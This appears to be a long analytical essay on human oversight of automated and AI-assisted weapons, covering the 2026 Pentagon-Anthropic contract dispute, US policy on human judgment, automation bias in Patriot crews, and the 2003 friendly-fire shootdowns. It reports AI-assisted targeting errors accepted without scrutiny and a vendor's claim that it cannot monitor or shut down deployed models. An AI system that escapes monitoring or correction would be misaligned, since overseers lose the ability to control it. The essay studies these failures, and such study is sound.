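Many of these questions came up in early 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had won a $200 million contract in July 2025, and the government accepted its usage restrictions at the time, according to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. The company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into all its contracts for AI services within 180 days.

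That month the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile if one were launched at the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called this account "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let Claude be used for missile defence. Both versions appear in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*.

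Michael's own account in the March podcast fits the company's version better on the main point, which is that Anthropic did not refuse to help with missile defence. He said Anthropic had offered him an exception for a Chinese hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm. SecurityWeek reported that he rejected the idea of exceptions altogether because he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. The negotiations lasted about three months, so Amodei may have hesitated at one meeting and his company agreed at another.

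Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current AI systems are too unreliable to run them without endangering troops and civilians. His objection is compatible with an exception for missile defence, at least in space. He was referring to models like Claude as they were in February 2026, not the older rule-based software in a Patriot battery. His claim is plausible, but neither side published error rates for such a model on radar tracks, so nobody can say how much more reliable a model would have to become.

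Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should set the exceptions. Anthropic wanted to keep its prohibition and agree exceptions to it, so a use that nobody had thought of would need the company's consent. Michael wanted a general permission, with the government deciding where to stop. If the military had built Claude into a battery that fires automatically at missiles and later wanted it to fire automatically at aircraft, it would have needed Anthropic's consent under the company's terms, but would only have had to follow its own rules under the Pentagon's.

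The Pentagon has a good case. Its officials answer to elected leaders, and a commander cannot renegotiate a contract during an attack. Anthropic itself said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because no American law bans them and the directive that restrains them is internal policy, which the department can change. Rosen argues that contracts, whichever side writes them, are a poor substitute for public rules.

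Michael also worried about a supplier that might pull out "in the middle". Anthropic later told a federal appeals court that it cannot monitor or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. If that is right, the company could not switch off a missile defence system during an attack. The model might still refuse a task, but the Pentagon could test for that before deployment.

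On 27 February Hegseth ordered his department to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and formal notice followed on 4 March. The Pentagon used a statute previously applied to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, such as Huawei. OpenAI accepted a contract that permits any lawful use, although Rosen notes that it reportedly also prohibits using the company's models to direct fully autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted a restriction from OpenAI similar to one it had refused from Anthropic. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot compare the terms.

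Anthropic sued. A judge in California suspended the measure in one case, while the appeals court in Washington declined to do so in the other and set a hearing for 19 May. Meanwhile, the company could not take part in new Pentagon contracts but could keep working for other agencies.

The president settled the question of exceptions for government contracts on 5 June. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), security agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their products. Nothing public suggests that the government had softened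 this position by December 2026.

### What American policy now requires

With the company's limits gone, the government's own rules matter more. The central rule, from the 2023 directive, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch wrote in March 2026 that Hegseth's January memo had "apparently removed" this requirement.

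The rule has always been less strict than it sounds. In 2018 the government called "appropriate" a flexible term and explained that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service says the required judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving the wording ambiguous. A commander who enables automatic fire against ballistic missiles for six hours may well have exercised enough judgment to comply.

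The directive's exemption for defence against sudden or massed attacks is also limited. It removes only the senior review, so the human-judgment rule, the legal review and the training and testing duties still apply. The Department of Defense must record why it considers a weapon exempt, and commanders need specific approval to use the weapon for non-exempt purposes. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets. The directive relies on a separate military dictionary to define that word, so its own text does not settle whether a crewed aircraft counts.

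In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review that some weapons require. Under a law for the 2026 budget year, the Defense Department must tell Congress about these waivers.

The directive allows for some mistakes. It calls for the department to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. It gives no figure for an acceptable level. The armed forces can set stricter rules for particular weapons, and one such rule bars uncrewed wingmen from releasing weapons by themselves.

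The January memo, issued under the Pentagon's new secondary name (Department of War, 2026), did not repeal any of this in its public text. Those six pages mention neither the directive nor human judgment. But the memo could still weaken the rule indirectly. In it, Hegseth created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and the directive is not a statute. He ordered staff to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo, and named testing among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo has a classified annex, which could contain a change to the rule.

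Later evidence suggests the rule remained in place. The department must notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. On 26 March, 76 days after the memo, the Congressional Research Service described the rule as current policy and the 2023 revision as the latest. In his June letter, Gallego also treated the directive as still in force.

The update the president ordered was due on 3 September. That week, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, urged the Pentagon to write human control into its systems. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by December 2026, so the 2023 rule is probably still in force. If so, American policy requires human judgment somewhere in the use of an air defence system, but not a human decision before each shot.

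The next version could require less. The White House memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. A brief chance to veto a shot would probably meet that definition. The military's targeting doctrine moved the same way in April, when a revision described future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Patriot and Phalanx can do both in automatic mode, so the statement can be true only if "AI" excludes their software.

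Congress may make the rule harder to change. The draft defence bill would write human judgment into law but does not say what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A law with the same vague wording would stop the Pentagon from dropping the requirement, but the Pentagon could still decide that switching on automatic mode satisfies it.

The Pentagon has sped up approval of counter-drone weapons in guidance that Hegseth reissued with corrections in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same weapon and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The rules for firing have not changed, according to the Pentagon's announcement (*Department of War Accelerates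 Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St Kitts Nevis Observer). The risk to friendly and civilian aircraft will depend largely on whether reviewers treat a move from a desert base to one near an airport as a material change.

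## The case that half-automatic control is the danger

The third view is that a person who can approve or stop a shot often has very little control over it, whereas in the first two views that person has some. Hawley (2017) argues this in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on his experience as an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He thinks that software is not yet reliable enough to fight without human help, and that people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. He calls this the "dangerous middle ground", a phrase he takes from a book on design by Donald Norman.

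"Half-automatic" covers both supervised automatic fire and semi-automatic fire. Most of Hawley's evidence is about supervising the automatic mode, and he says that operators still control Patriot in semi-automatic mode. A distracted operator endangers a friendly fighter only in automatic mode, but if the operator wrongly believes a "missile" label, the fighter is lost in either mode. So Hawley's criticism applies to semi-automatic fire mainly where operators approve without checking.

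An engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly, and Hawley's early studies suggested that the logic handled unusual or ambiguous situations too poorly to be used against aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but changed its mind after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. In 1992 Hawley wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* as a warning, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

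After Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, a member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that this paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The remark comes from Hawley's own account, but a prediction made eleven years earlier is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Hawley acknowledges that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error that will occur, but not when or how often.

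### Why supervisors miss mistakes

The trouble starts with how designers divide work between the machine and its operators. Hawley and colleagues describe a common approach in which the machine gets every task it can do and people get the rest, which may not make a sensible job. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army fitted Patriot to its crews, reports that the system's developers paid little attention to what these leftover tasks were, whether operators could do them, or how to train people for them.

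One task left to the operator is keeping watch. Vigilance studies cited by Hawley and colleagues found that even highly motivated people struggle to keep an effective watch on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job in 2004 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Designers often make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but an operator can write entries without thinking about what they mean. The half-hour figure suggests that a twelve-hour shift, like the one at Tower 22, demands more attention than people can sustain, though it can't be used to estimate how often a Patriot crew would miss a track. Replacing the person at the screen every half hour would help, but each new operator would need time to learn what was in the sky.

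An attentive operator may still fail to doubt the machine. People who rely on automated decisions pay less attention to contradictory information, which is the core of automation bias. Experience reinforces this habit. If the software mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator sees 20 tracks per shift, he will see a wrong label about once in 50 shifts. In the other 49, checking the labels slows him down without changing the result.

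The Army made this worse and was partly responsible for the crews' trust in the system. Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", as Hawley puts it. A series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training did not cover this.

More reliable software can even weaken the human check. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which automation did more harm when it failed the more reliable it otherwise was. Let e be the share of the software's proposed shots that are aimed at the wrong aircraft, and c the share of those that the operator catches. The share of proposals that end in a wrongful shot is then

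e × (1 − c)

Suppose that an upgrade cuts the software's error rate, e, from 1% to 0.1%, but the operator sees so few mistakes that he catches only 20% of them instead of 80%. Wrongful shots fall from 0.2% of proposals to 0.08%. This is a 2.5-fold reduction, compared with the tenfold reduction expected from testing the software alone.

Operators also lose skills that they do not use. The evidence comes largely from other fields, such as pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect in air defence than to its size. Crews who rarely have to act together can also lose the ability to coordinate. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom Hawley and colleagues quote, worried in 1987 that automated systems were "riding on the skills" of people who had once run them by hand. A soldier who learns the job in automatic mode never acquires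 those skills. Regular simulator sessions help, but they cannot reproduce faults that are still unknown.

To step in, the operator also needs situation awareness, the psychologists' term for noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. People who have been out of the control loop are slower to detect that something is wrong and to act on it. In the earlier example of the returning fighter, five minutes is plenty for an operator who has followed the day's flights. One who looks up when an alarm sounds must first find out which aircraft are due back, which firing order is in force and whether the data link is working. If the target is a ballistic missile that leaves him 33 seconds, he may not have time to check all three.

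Bode and Watts point out that operators may have to second-guess the machine without a workable idea of how it reaches its decisions. Patriot uses more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage an air battle. When the symbol for a ballistic missile appears on the screen, even a rested, sceptical and skilled operator cannot tell from it alone whether the track has fitted the profile closely for 20 seconds or barely for three.

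### A crew that controls nothing

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. In the formula, this is the case where c is close to zero. The crew can veto a shot, but the battery fires at the same aircraft as it would without them.

The Army could test this claim by showing crews a mixture of right and wrong labels and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject. Its operational tests of Patriot software upgrades were close to such a test. Hawley writes, without giving a count, that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in these tests, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not trained for. The tests are in one way better evidence than the shootdowns, because nobody selected them for having ended badly.

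Hawley sometimes goes further, saying he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job and calling reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". But he still recommends better training, which would be pointless if no crew could ever do the job. He also names organisations that stay reliable in complex and unpredictable conditions, such as nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. The most consistent reading is that training can raise c a good deal but cannot bring it near 100%.

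Hawley is just as sceptical about laws that require human control. In 1987 Congress barred agencies from developing certain missile defences that could open fire without an "affirmative human decision". He says the requirement had little effect because officials considered it met by not much more than "a warm body at the system's control station". But the passage he quotes from the law covers strategic defences against missiles in the early phases of flight, and Patriot is not obviously one of them. The law's failure to change Patriot is therefore weak evidence that a better-written law would fail too.

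Bode and Watts want such a law, but one that requires more than a person's presence. They argue that human control of air defences has become meaningless in two senses. Speed and complexity leave operators unable to deliberate, and each upgrade has given a little more of the work to the machine, so "control" has come to mean less over the decades. They also think that states, by using these systems for so long, have set an unspoken standard for how small the human role may be, which could undermine the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

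They would write three conditions into international law, in addition to the power to call off an attack. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. He must also know enough about the situation around him and be able to question the machine's output instead of trusting it too much. These conditions are more precise than the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and an inspector could check at least the first by examining operators. They are also very demanding. Nobody can question the machine's output in the 3 seconds that a fast sea-skimming missile leaves, so a strict reading would forbid a ship from defending itself automatically against one.

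Bode and Watts's evidence supports a narrower claim than the word "meaningless" suggests. They studied in detail four air defence systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Such cases can show how human control fails but not how often, because there is usually no public inquiry when an operator stops a wrongful shot. They say only that control has become meaningless "in some situations".

### What the Army changed

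General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory in 2004 to explain how the shootdowns happened. Hawley's team reported that autumn and then spent five years helping the Army act on its advice, as he recounts in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The proposals concerned training, crew turnover, what the display shows the operator, and how much authority the software has.

The Army's own inquiry had criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of judgment. A crew that has practised only routines may not know what to do when a track makes no sense. Hawley wants hands-on practice with difficult cases instead. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also asked for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

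Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school tested this in a demonstration course for soldiers from a working Patriot unit, with training equipment, new lessons and experienced operators as instructors. The course used deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on particular weaknesses and get feedback each time. Armed Forces Journal reports that the training worked well and that participants received it well, but gives no scores. Afterwards the Army let units acquire the extra equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought was the most important part.

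Crew turnover limits what any course, even a longer one, can achieve. Developing a merely competent operator takes several years of full-time work, according to the research Hawley relies on, and the Army's personnel system moves soldiers to other jobs before then. It also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

Hawley and colleagues recommend that displays give immediate feedback and show clearly whether the person or the computer is in charge, and that software do the task roughly as its user would. They also report Bainbridge's advice that an automatic system should signal unmistakably when it is drifting towards failure. A missile battery's display could show how closely a track fits the missile profile, how long it has fitted, and which other label nearly fits. An operator who saw "ballistic missile, weak match, 3 seconds" would have a reason to pause. The Army took a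 smaller step and taught trainees how to query the system about its labels. That helps operators who already doubt a label, but not those whose automation bias keeps them from doubting it.

Staged authority means giving the software more or less freedom as the situation changes. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which adjustable automation led to better performance than a fixed division of labour. Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, is mostly all or nothing. After 2003 some units kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic fire. The Army then added a feature called Weapon Safe, which prevents it without the drawbacks of standby by requiring an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement.

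Weapon Safe was probably the easiest of these remedies for the Army to adopt, because it changed the equipment rather than soldiers' careers. It deals well with inattention, since a missile no longer launches by default when the operator is distracted. It does much less about automation bias, because an operator who believes the system's label for a target will consent to firing. Armed Forces Journal also notes that design changes created a need for more training.

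By 2017, Hawley thought the Army's most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army had added oversight of firing decisions and put cases like those of 2003 into its courses. But it had not made training substantially longer, and crews still did not stay in their jobs long enough to become really proficient. Bode and Watts add that some follow-up training tests did not run as planned and never led to significant changes.

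Hawley was judging how the Army had received his own advice, so an outside opinion is useful. J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said after a Patriot test that the system required expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard", according to Armed Forces Journal. His remark supports Hawley on training, though it is old and may not describe the Army today.

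In the more recent Tower 22 attack, the tired, poorly drilled crew had no automatic weapon to supervise. Long watches and weak training can evidently cause a crew to fail even when little is automated, so removing automation would not by itself fix those problems.

### Human oversight outside air defence

In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (October 2026), the journalist Joshua Keating extends the argument to military AI in general. He starts from a CNN report about the war with Iran. The American military had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their data, but that AI makes it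 easier for them to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

Keating also cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that proposed people to bomb in Gaza, even though up to 10% of its identifications were wrong. His third case is an American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people, probably because of outdated data in a targeting system. Palantir, which makes the system, responded by having the software re-check its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. This improves e in the formula without relying on the operator to catch more errors.

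These cases suggest that slowing down the decision is not enough. An analyst has far more time than an air defence operator, but one still produced a false report that others acted on. The common cause is probably that people received a conclusion without the evidence for it. In the ship case, someone did catch the error, as human oversight is meant to do. But nobody has said publicly how the error was discovered or how the analyst used AI, so the case is weak evidence about any particular mechanism.

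Keating describes automation bias partly as a pattern in which total errors fall while the share due to people rises. That pattern is not worrying in itself. If automation cuts total errors from 100 to 20 and human errors from 60 to 15, the human share rises from 60% to 75% even though people make far fewer mistakes. The better evidence for bias is that people overlook signs of trouble that the machine has not flagged. Keating's counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly disbelieved a computer warning of an American missile launch. His case shows that a supervisor can catch a machine's mistake, but it is unclear how often an ordinary crew would.

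### Automate more, or less?

Some people use these findings to argue for full automation, since removing an operator who catches almost no errors would do little harm. This argument holds only if the software alone is accurate enough for the targets in question. In the example above, the operator caught only 20% of errors, but removing him would still raise wrongful shots from 0.08% of proposals to 0.1%. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how many attackers get through because he delays or wrongly stops a shot.

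Hawley accepts the premise for large ballistic missile attacks. Such an attack would overwhelm a crew, and an operator who trusts the software too little becomes a danger himself. He rejects automatic mode against conventional air threats because he thinks its logic is too brittle for them.

The same findings can support more manual control, if people who do the work themselves have enough time and make fewer fatal mistakes than people who supervise. They often have enough time against aircraft, but it is less clear that they make fewer mistakes, given the shootdowns over the Red Sea and Kuwait. A paper from 2000 that Hawley and colleagues discuss argues for an active human role to keep people in practice, even if full automation would in theory perform better.

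Hawley and colleagues also suggest how to choose between the two. If designers can specify a task completely, a computer will do it faster and more reliably than a person, who adds little. The more ambiguous the task, the more a person can contribute. This fits the rule in the Patriot manual but has the same weakness, because a mislabelled fighter looks like a clear case.

A third possibility is to keep half-automatic control and fix it, which requires armed forces to train crews for years and then keep them in their posts. The US Army had not done this by 2017. Running Golden Dome's fire control with two people instead of a dozen, as planned, would make this harder unless those two are far better trained than the crews Hawley studied.

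## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. On 24 March, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar that was tracking it. Hawley uses the two shootdowns to explain why supervisors of automated weapons miss mistakes. They are also relevant to the other two views, because a crew probably chose to fire at the Tornado, while an automatic launch probably brought down the F/A-18.

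The Defense Science Board (2005) put the Patriot force at up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four allied countries. A fire unit consists of a radar, a control van and launchers. The units were deployed to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles and had no role against aircraft, though they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Iraqi jets never counterattacked, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Nearly every military aircraft that a Patriot crew saw was therefore friendly.

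### The British Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of two aircraft returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March (still 22 March in London), it had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both men on board instantly. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the jet's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Its findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

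The battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The software's criteria for that label were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met them when it started to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the jet's path changed.

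*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (McCarthy, 2013) gives an approximate timeline in which the battery detected the Tornado when it returned to Kuwaiti airspace, before it descended. If that is right, the crew may have had another clue that the track was an aircraft, because it had moved like one before its descent resembled a missile's.

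Both kinds of IFF failed. The battery's equipment for the encrypted signal, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the jet's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked the Mode 4 system before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not reported a problem either. But the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any query during the mission.

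Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, and the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor. Loading the codes might not have saved the jet, because a power failure could have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The board rejected early news reports that blamed the airmen for leaving the IFF off. It concluded that the navigator had not switched the system off, either deliberately or by accident, and it had evidence that he checked the switches at the right times.

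Other units had information that could have saved the aircraft. Air traffic control had cleared the Tornado, ZG710, to land, and the IFF on the other jet in the pair was working, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. ZG710 was also following the published speed and height for a return to the base. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The board thought that a crew with more information from other units would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

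The airmen could not have made up for this, because the procedure for returning without IFF helped only crews who knew that theirs had failed. The return route was also a weak point, because its planners had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles were likely to fly.

The rules of engagement allowed the battery to defend itself against an anti-radiation missile. According to The Cove, the battery was under "weapons tight", an order to fire only at targets identified as hostile. The order did not protect the Tornado, because the crew treated the software's label as a hostile identification.

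American investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board named eight contributory factors, and five concerned the battery: its missile criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolation, and IFF procedures.

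### Who fired at the Tornado

Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* says that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was lost, firing at threats unless a human overrode them. The British board instead wrote that the crew "launched the missile", that they had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and that a delay would probably have led the software to relabel the aircraft. By the board's account, the crew chose to fire because they believed the software's label for the aircraft. The board had seen the witness statements, so its account is the best public evidence.

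Some of the confusion probably comes from the word "autonomous". The board listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) then reported that the system had been "operating in autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take to mean that it fired by itself.

The American studies do not establish whether the system fired automatically or a person approved the shots. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic", but it was describing Patriot operations in the war as a whole. In his 2007 study, Hawley blamed both shootdowns partly on automation bias, which suggests that a person had accepted the machine's recommendation. In 2017, however, he wrote that units put their launchers on standby after the Tornado was shot down so that the system could "remain in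 automatic engagement mode" without firing. This implies that at least some units had been using automatic fire.

All these accounts could be true if the battery's automatic mode covered only ballistic missiles and the crew had to approve fire at anti-radiation missiles. A mode limited to ballistic missiles did exist, because the batteries in the F/A-18 case were using it. But the British board did not say how this crew had set the system, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

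Sources also differ on how much time the crew had. The British board gives about one minute and Hawley less than ten seconds, while The Cove puts three minutes between the label's appearance and the destruction of the jet. They may be counting from different moments. If the board is right about both the time and the crew's decision to fire, the crew had time for at least one radio call to the neighbouring battery, and having a human decide did not save the Tornado. The Army had trained the crew to engage early and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

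### An F-16 attacks a Patriot radar

The day after the Tornado was lost, an F-16 pilot near Najaf in Iraq noticed that a ground radar was tracking him. He fired a HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals, and knocked out a Patriot battery's radar without hurting anyone. Trench Art reports that the Air Force called this an accident and said the pilot had not known whose radar it was. One F-16 pilot was unapologetic and said the Patriot crews were "now down one radar".

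Only StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) describes how the battery was set. In its unofficial account, the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, the battery was tracking a friendly jet with nobody at the controls. It did not fire before the HARM hit, but this is weak evidence that the automatic mode was safe, because the battery might have fired if the HARM had arrived later.

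A radar has to track an object before anyone can identify it, so tracking a friendly aircraft is not a malfunction. But pilots could learn from a cockpit warning only that a radar was tracking them, and after the Tornado was shot down they had reason to fear that a missile would follow. Trench Art quotes a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth, who found that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi missile system. When a Patriot radar locked on, some pilots manoeuvred violently, released strips of metal to confuse it, and asked the airborne radar controllers to have the battery break its lock.

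The HARM was the only real anti-radiation missile in the three incidents. Patriot did not stop it from hitting its target, even though the system's criteria for such missiles were so broad that it had misidentified a friendly jet as one. One case cannot show how well Patriot defends itself, particularly if the crew was in a shelter, but it suggests that accepting more false alarms does not guarantee protection from the real threat.

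### The American F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White flew an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. UPI (2003) reported that he named American Patriot missiles as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home. His father later said that the pilots' only warning was the news about the Tornado.

There was more reason to worry about the Patriot units than White knew. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) described his time as a television reporter embedded with the battalion that later shot White down. In Kuwait, before the invasion, he watched soldiers track what looked like an incoming ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the radar showed missiles that did not exist.

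A Patriot battery in Jordan had already had trouble with false tracks. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody passed this on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews had to learn to recognise them during real operations.

Riggs had left the battery by the night of the 2 April shootdown and relied on unnamed sources, so his account of it is weaker evidence than his account of what he witnessed himself. He is also inconsistent about the Tornado, saying in one passage that it appeared on the radar as a cruise missile and in another that it appeared as a ballistic missile.

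Shortly after midnight that day, White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, returning to their ship. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which recorded the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, the crew of a second battery, closer to the front, also saw a missile and concluded that it was heading for them. This account is from US Central Command's summary of its investigation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Investigators found that the matching reports had made all three crews "increasingly confident".

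Unlike in the Tornado case, where the crew had too little contact with other units, contact made things worse here. The three crews were using the same kind of radar and software, so one fault could mislead them all, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Hawley writes that investigators later traced the false missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

After the loss of the Tornado, the battalion's launchers were on standby. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

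Other accounts give people a more direct role. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study cited by Brookings, an operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". But Riggs's sources, like Hawley, said that an order to ready the launchers triggered an automatic launch. These versions could both be true if Central Command was describing the order by its effect, since Hawley himself calls it "tantamount to an order to engage".

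Hawley's version is probably the most accurate, because he had access to the inquiry reports and Riggs had published the same sequence of events 13 years earlier. Nobody can check it against recordings because, according to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working.

A speed check might have stopped the launch. Riggs writes that an operator could press a tab to see whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, perhaps four times as fast as a cruising jet. But the predicted point of impact was the battery itself, and the interceptors launched before anyone checked the target's speed.

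About 100 miles to the south, the other F/A-18 also began to appear as a ballistic missile on a Patriot crew's screen, and the crew had orders to launch. According to Riggs's sources, the officers there waited to examine the flight data, and the second pilot survived. The two batteries had similar equipment and faced a similar error on the same night. The main known difference was that the southern battery was further from the supposed threat and its crew had more time.

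The software may never have labelled White's jet a missile. Central Command said that operators had mistaken the aircraft for one, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. In 2017 he suggested instead that the track did not correspond to any real object, and that the interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, and detected the F/A-18. If so, the crew may not have known that an aircraft was near their target.

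If the track was White's jet, a valid IFF reply could have exposed the error, but querying a phantom track would have produced no reply even if the jet's transponder was working. Neither Hawley's account nor The Washington Post's describes any IFF reply from the aircraft.

Riggs writes that Patriot units were on "weapons free", which he defines as permission for a battalion to launch without higher approval. The term usually means something else, so he may have been describing who could authorise a shot rather than which tracks a crew could shoot at. Either way, the battalion could fire without asking anyone outside it, such as an air force controller who might have known that two F/A-18s were passing.

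The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not ended the engagement after launch, when the interceptor could still have been destroyed in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why the first changes did not prevent the second shootdown

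Putting the launchers on standby was meant to give commanders a second look before the system fired, but it left the automatic mode on. Returning a launcher to ready therefore also removed the last obstacle to an automatic launch, so an officer could not safely use that order just to prepare the launcher. The later Weapon Safe feature requires explicit consent to each engagement, which allows a launcher to be made ready without letting it fire automatically.

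Standby also did not correct the false labels. The battalion already knew from its weeks in Kuwait that Patriot could show friendly jets as missiles, but crews still had no reliable way to tell false tracks from real ones. The second look helped only if the officer had a reason to doubt the track and time to examine it.

The British remedies dealt mainly with the Tornado's faults. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. These were sensible responses to a transponder that does not reply, but they would not have helped White if the battery was firing at a false target.

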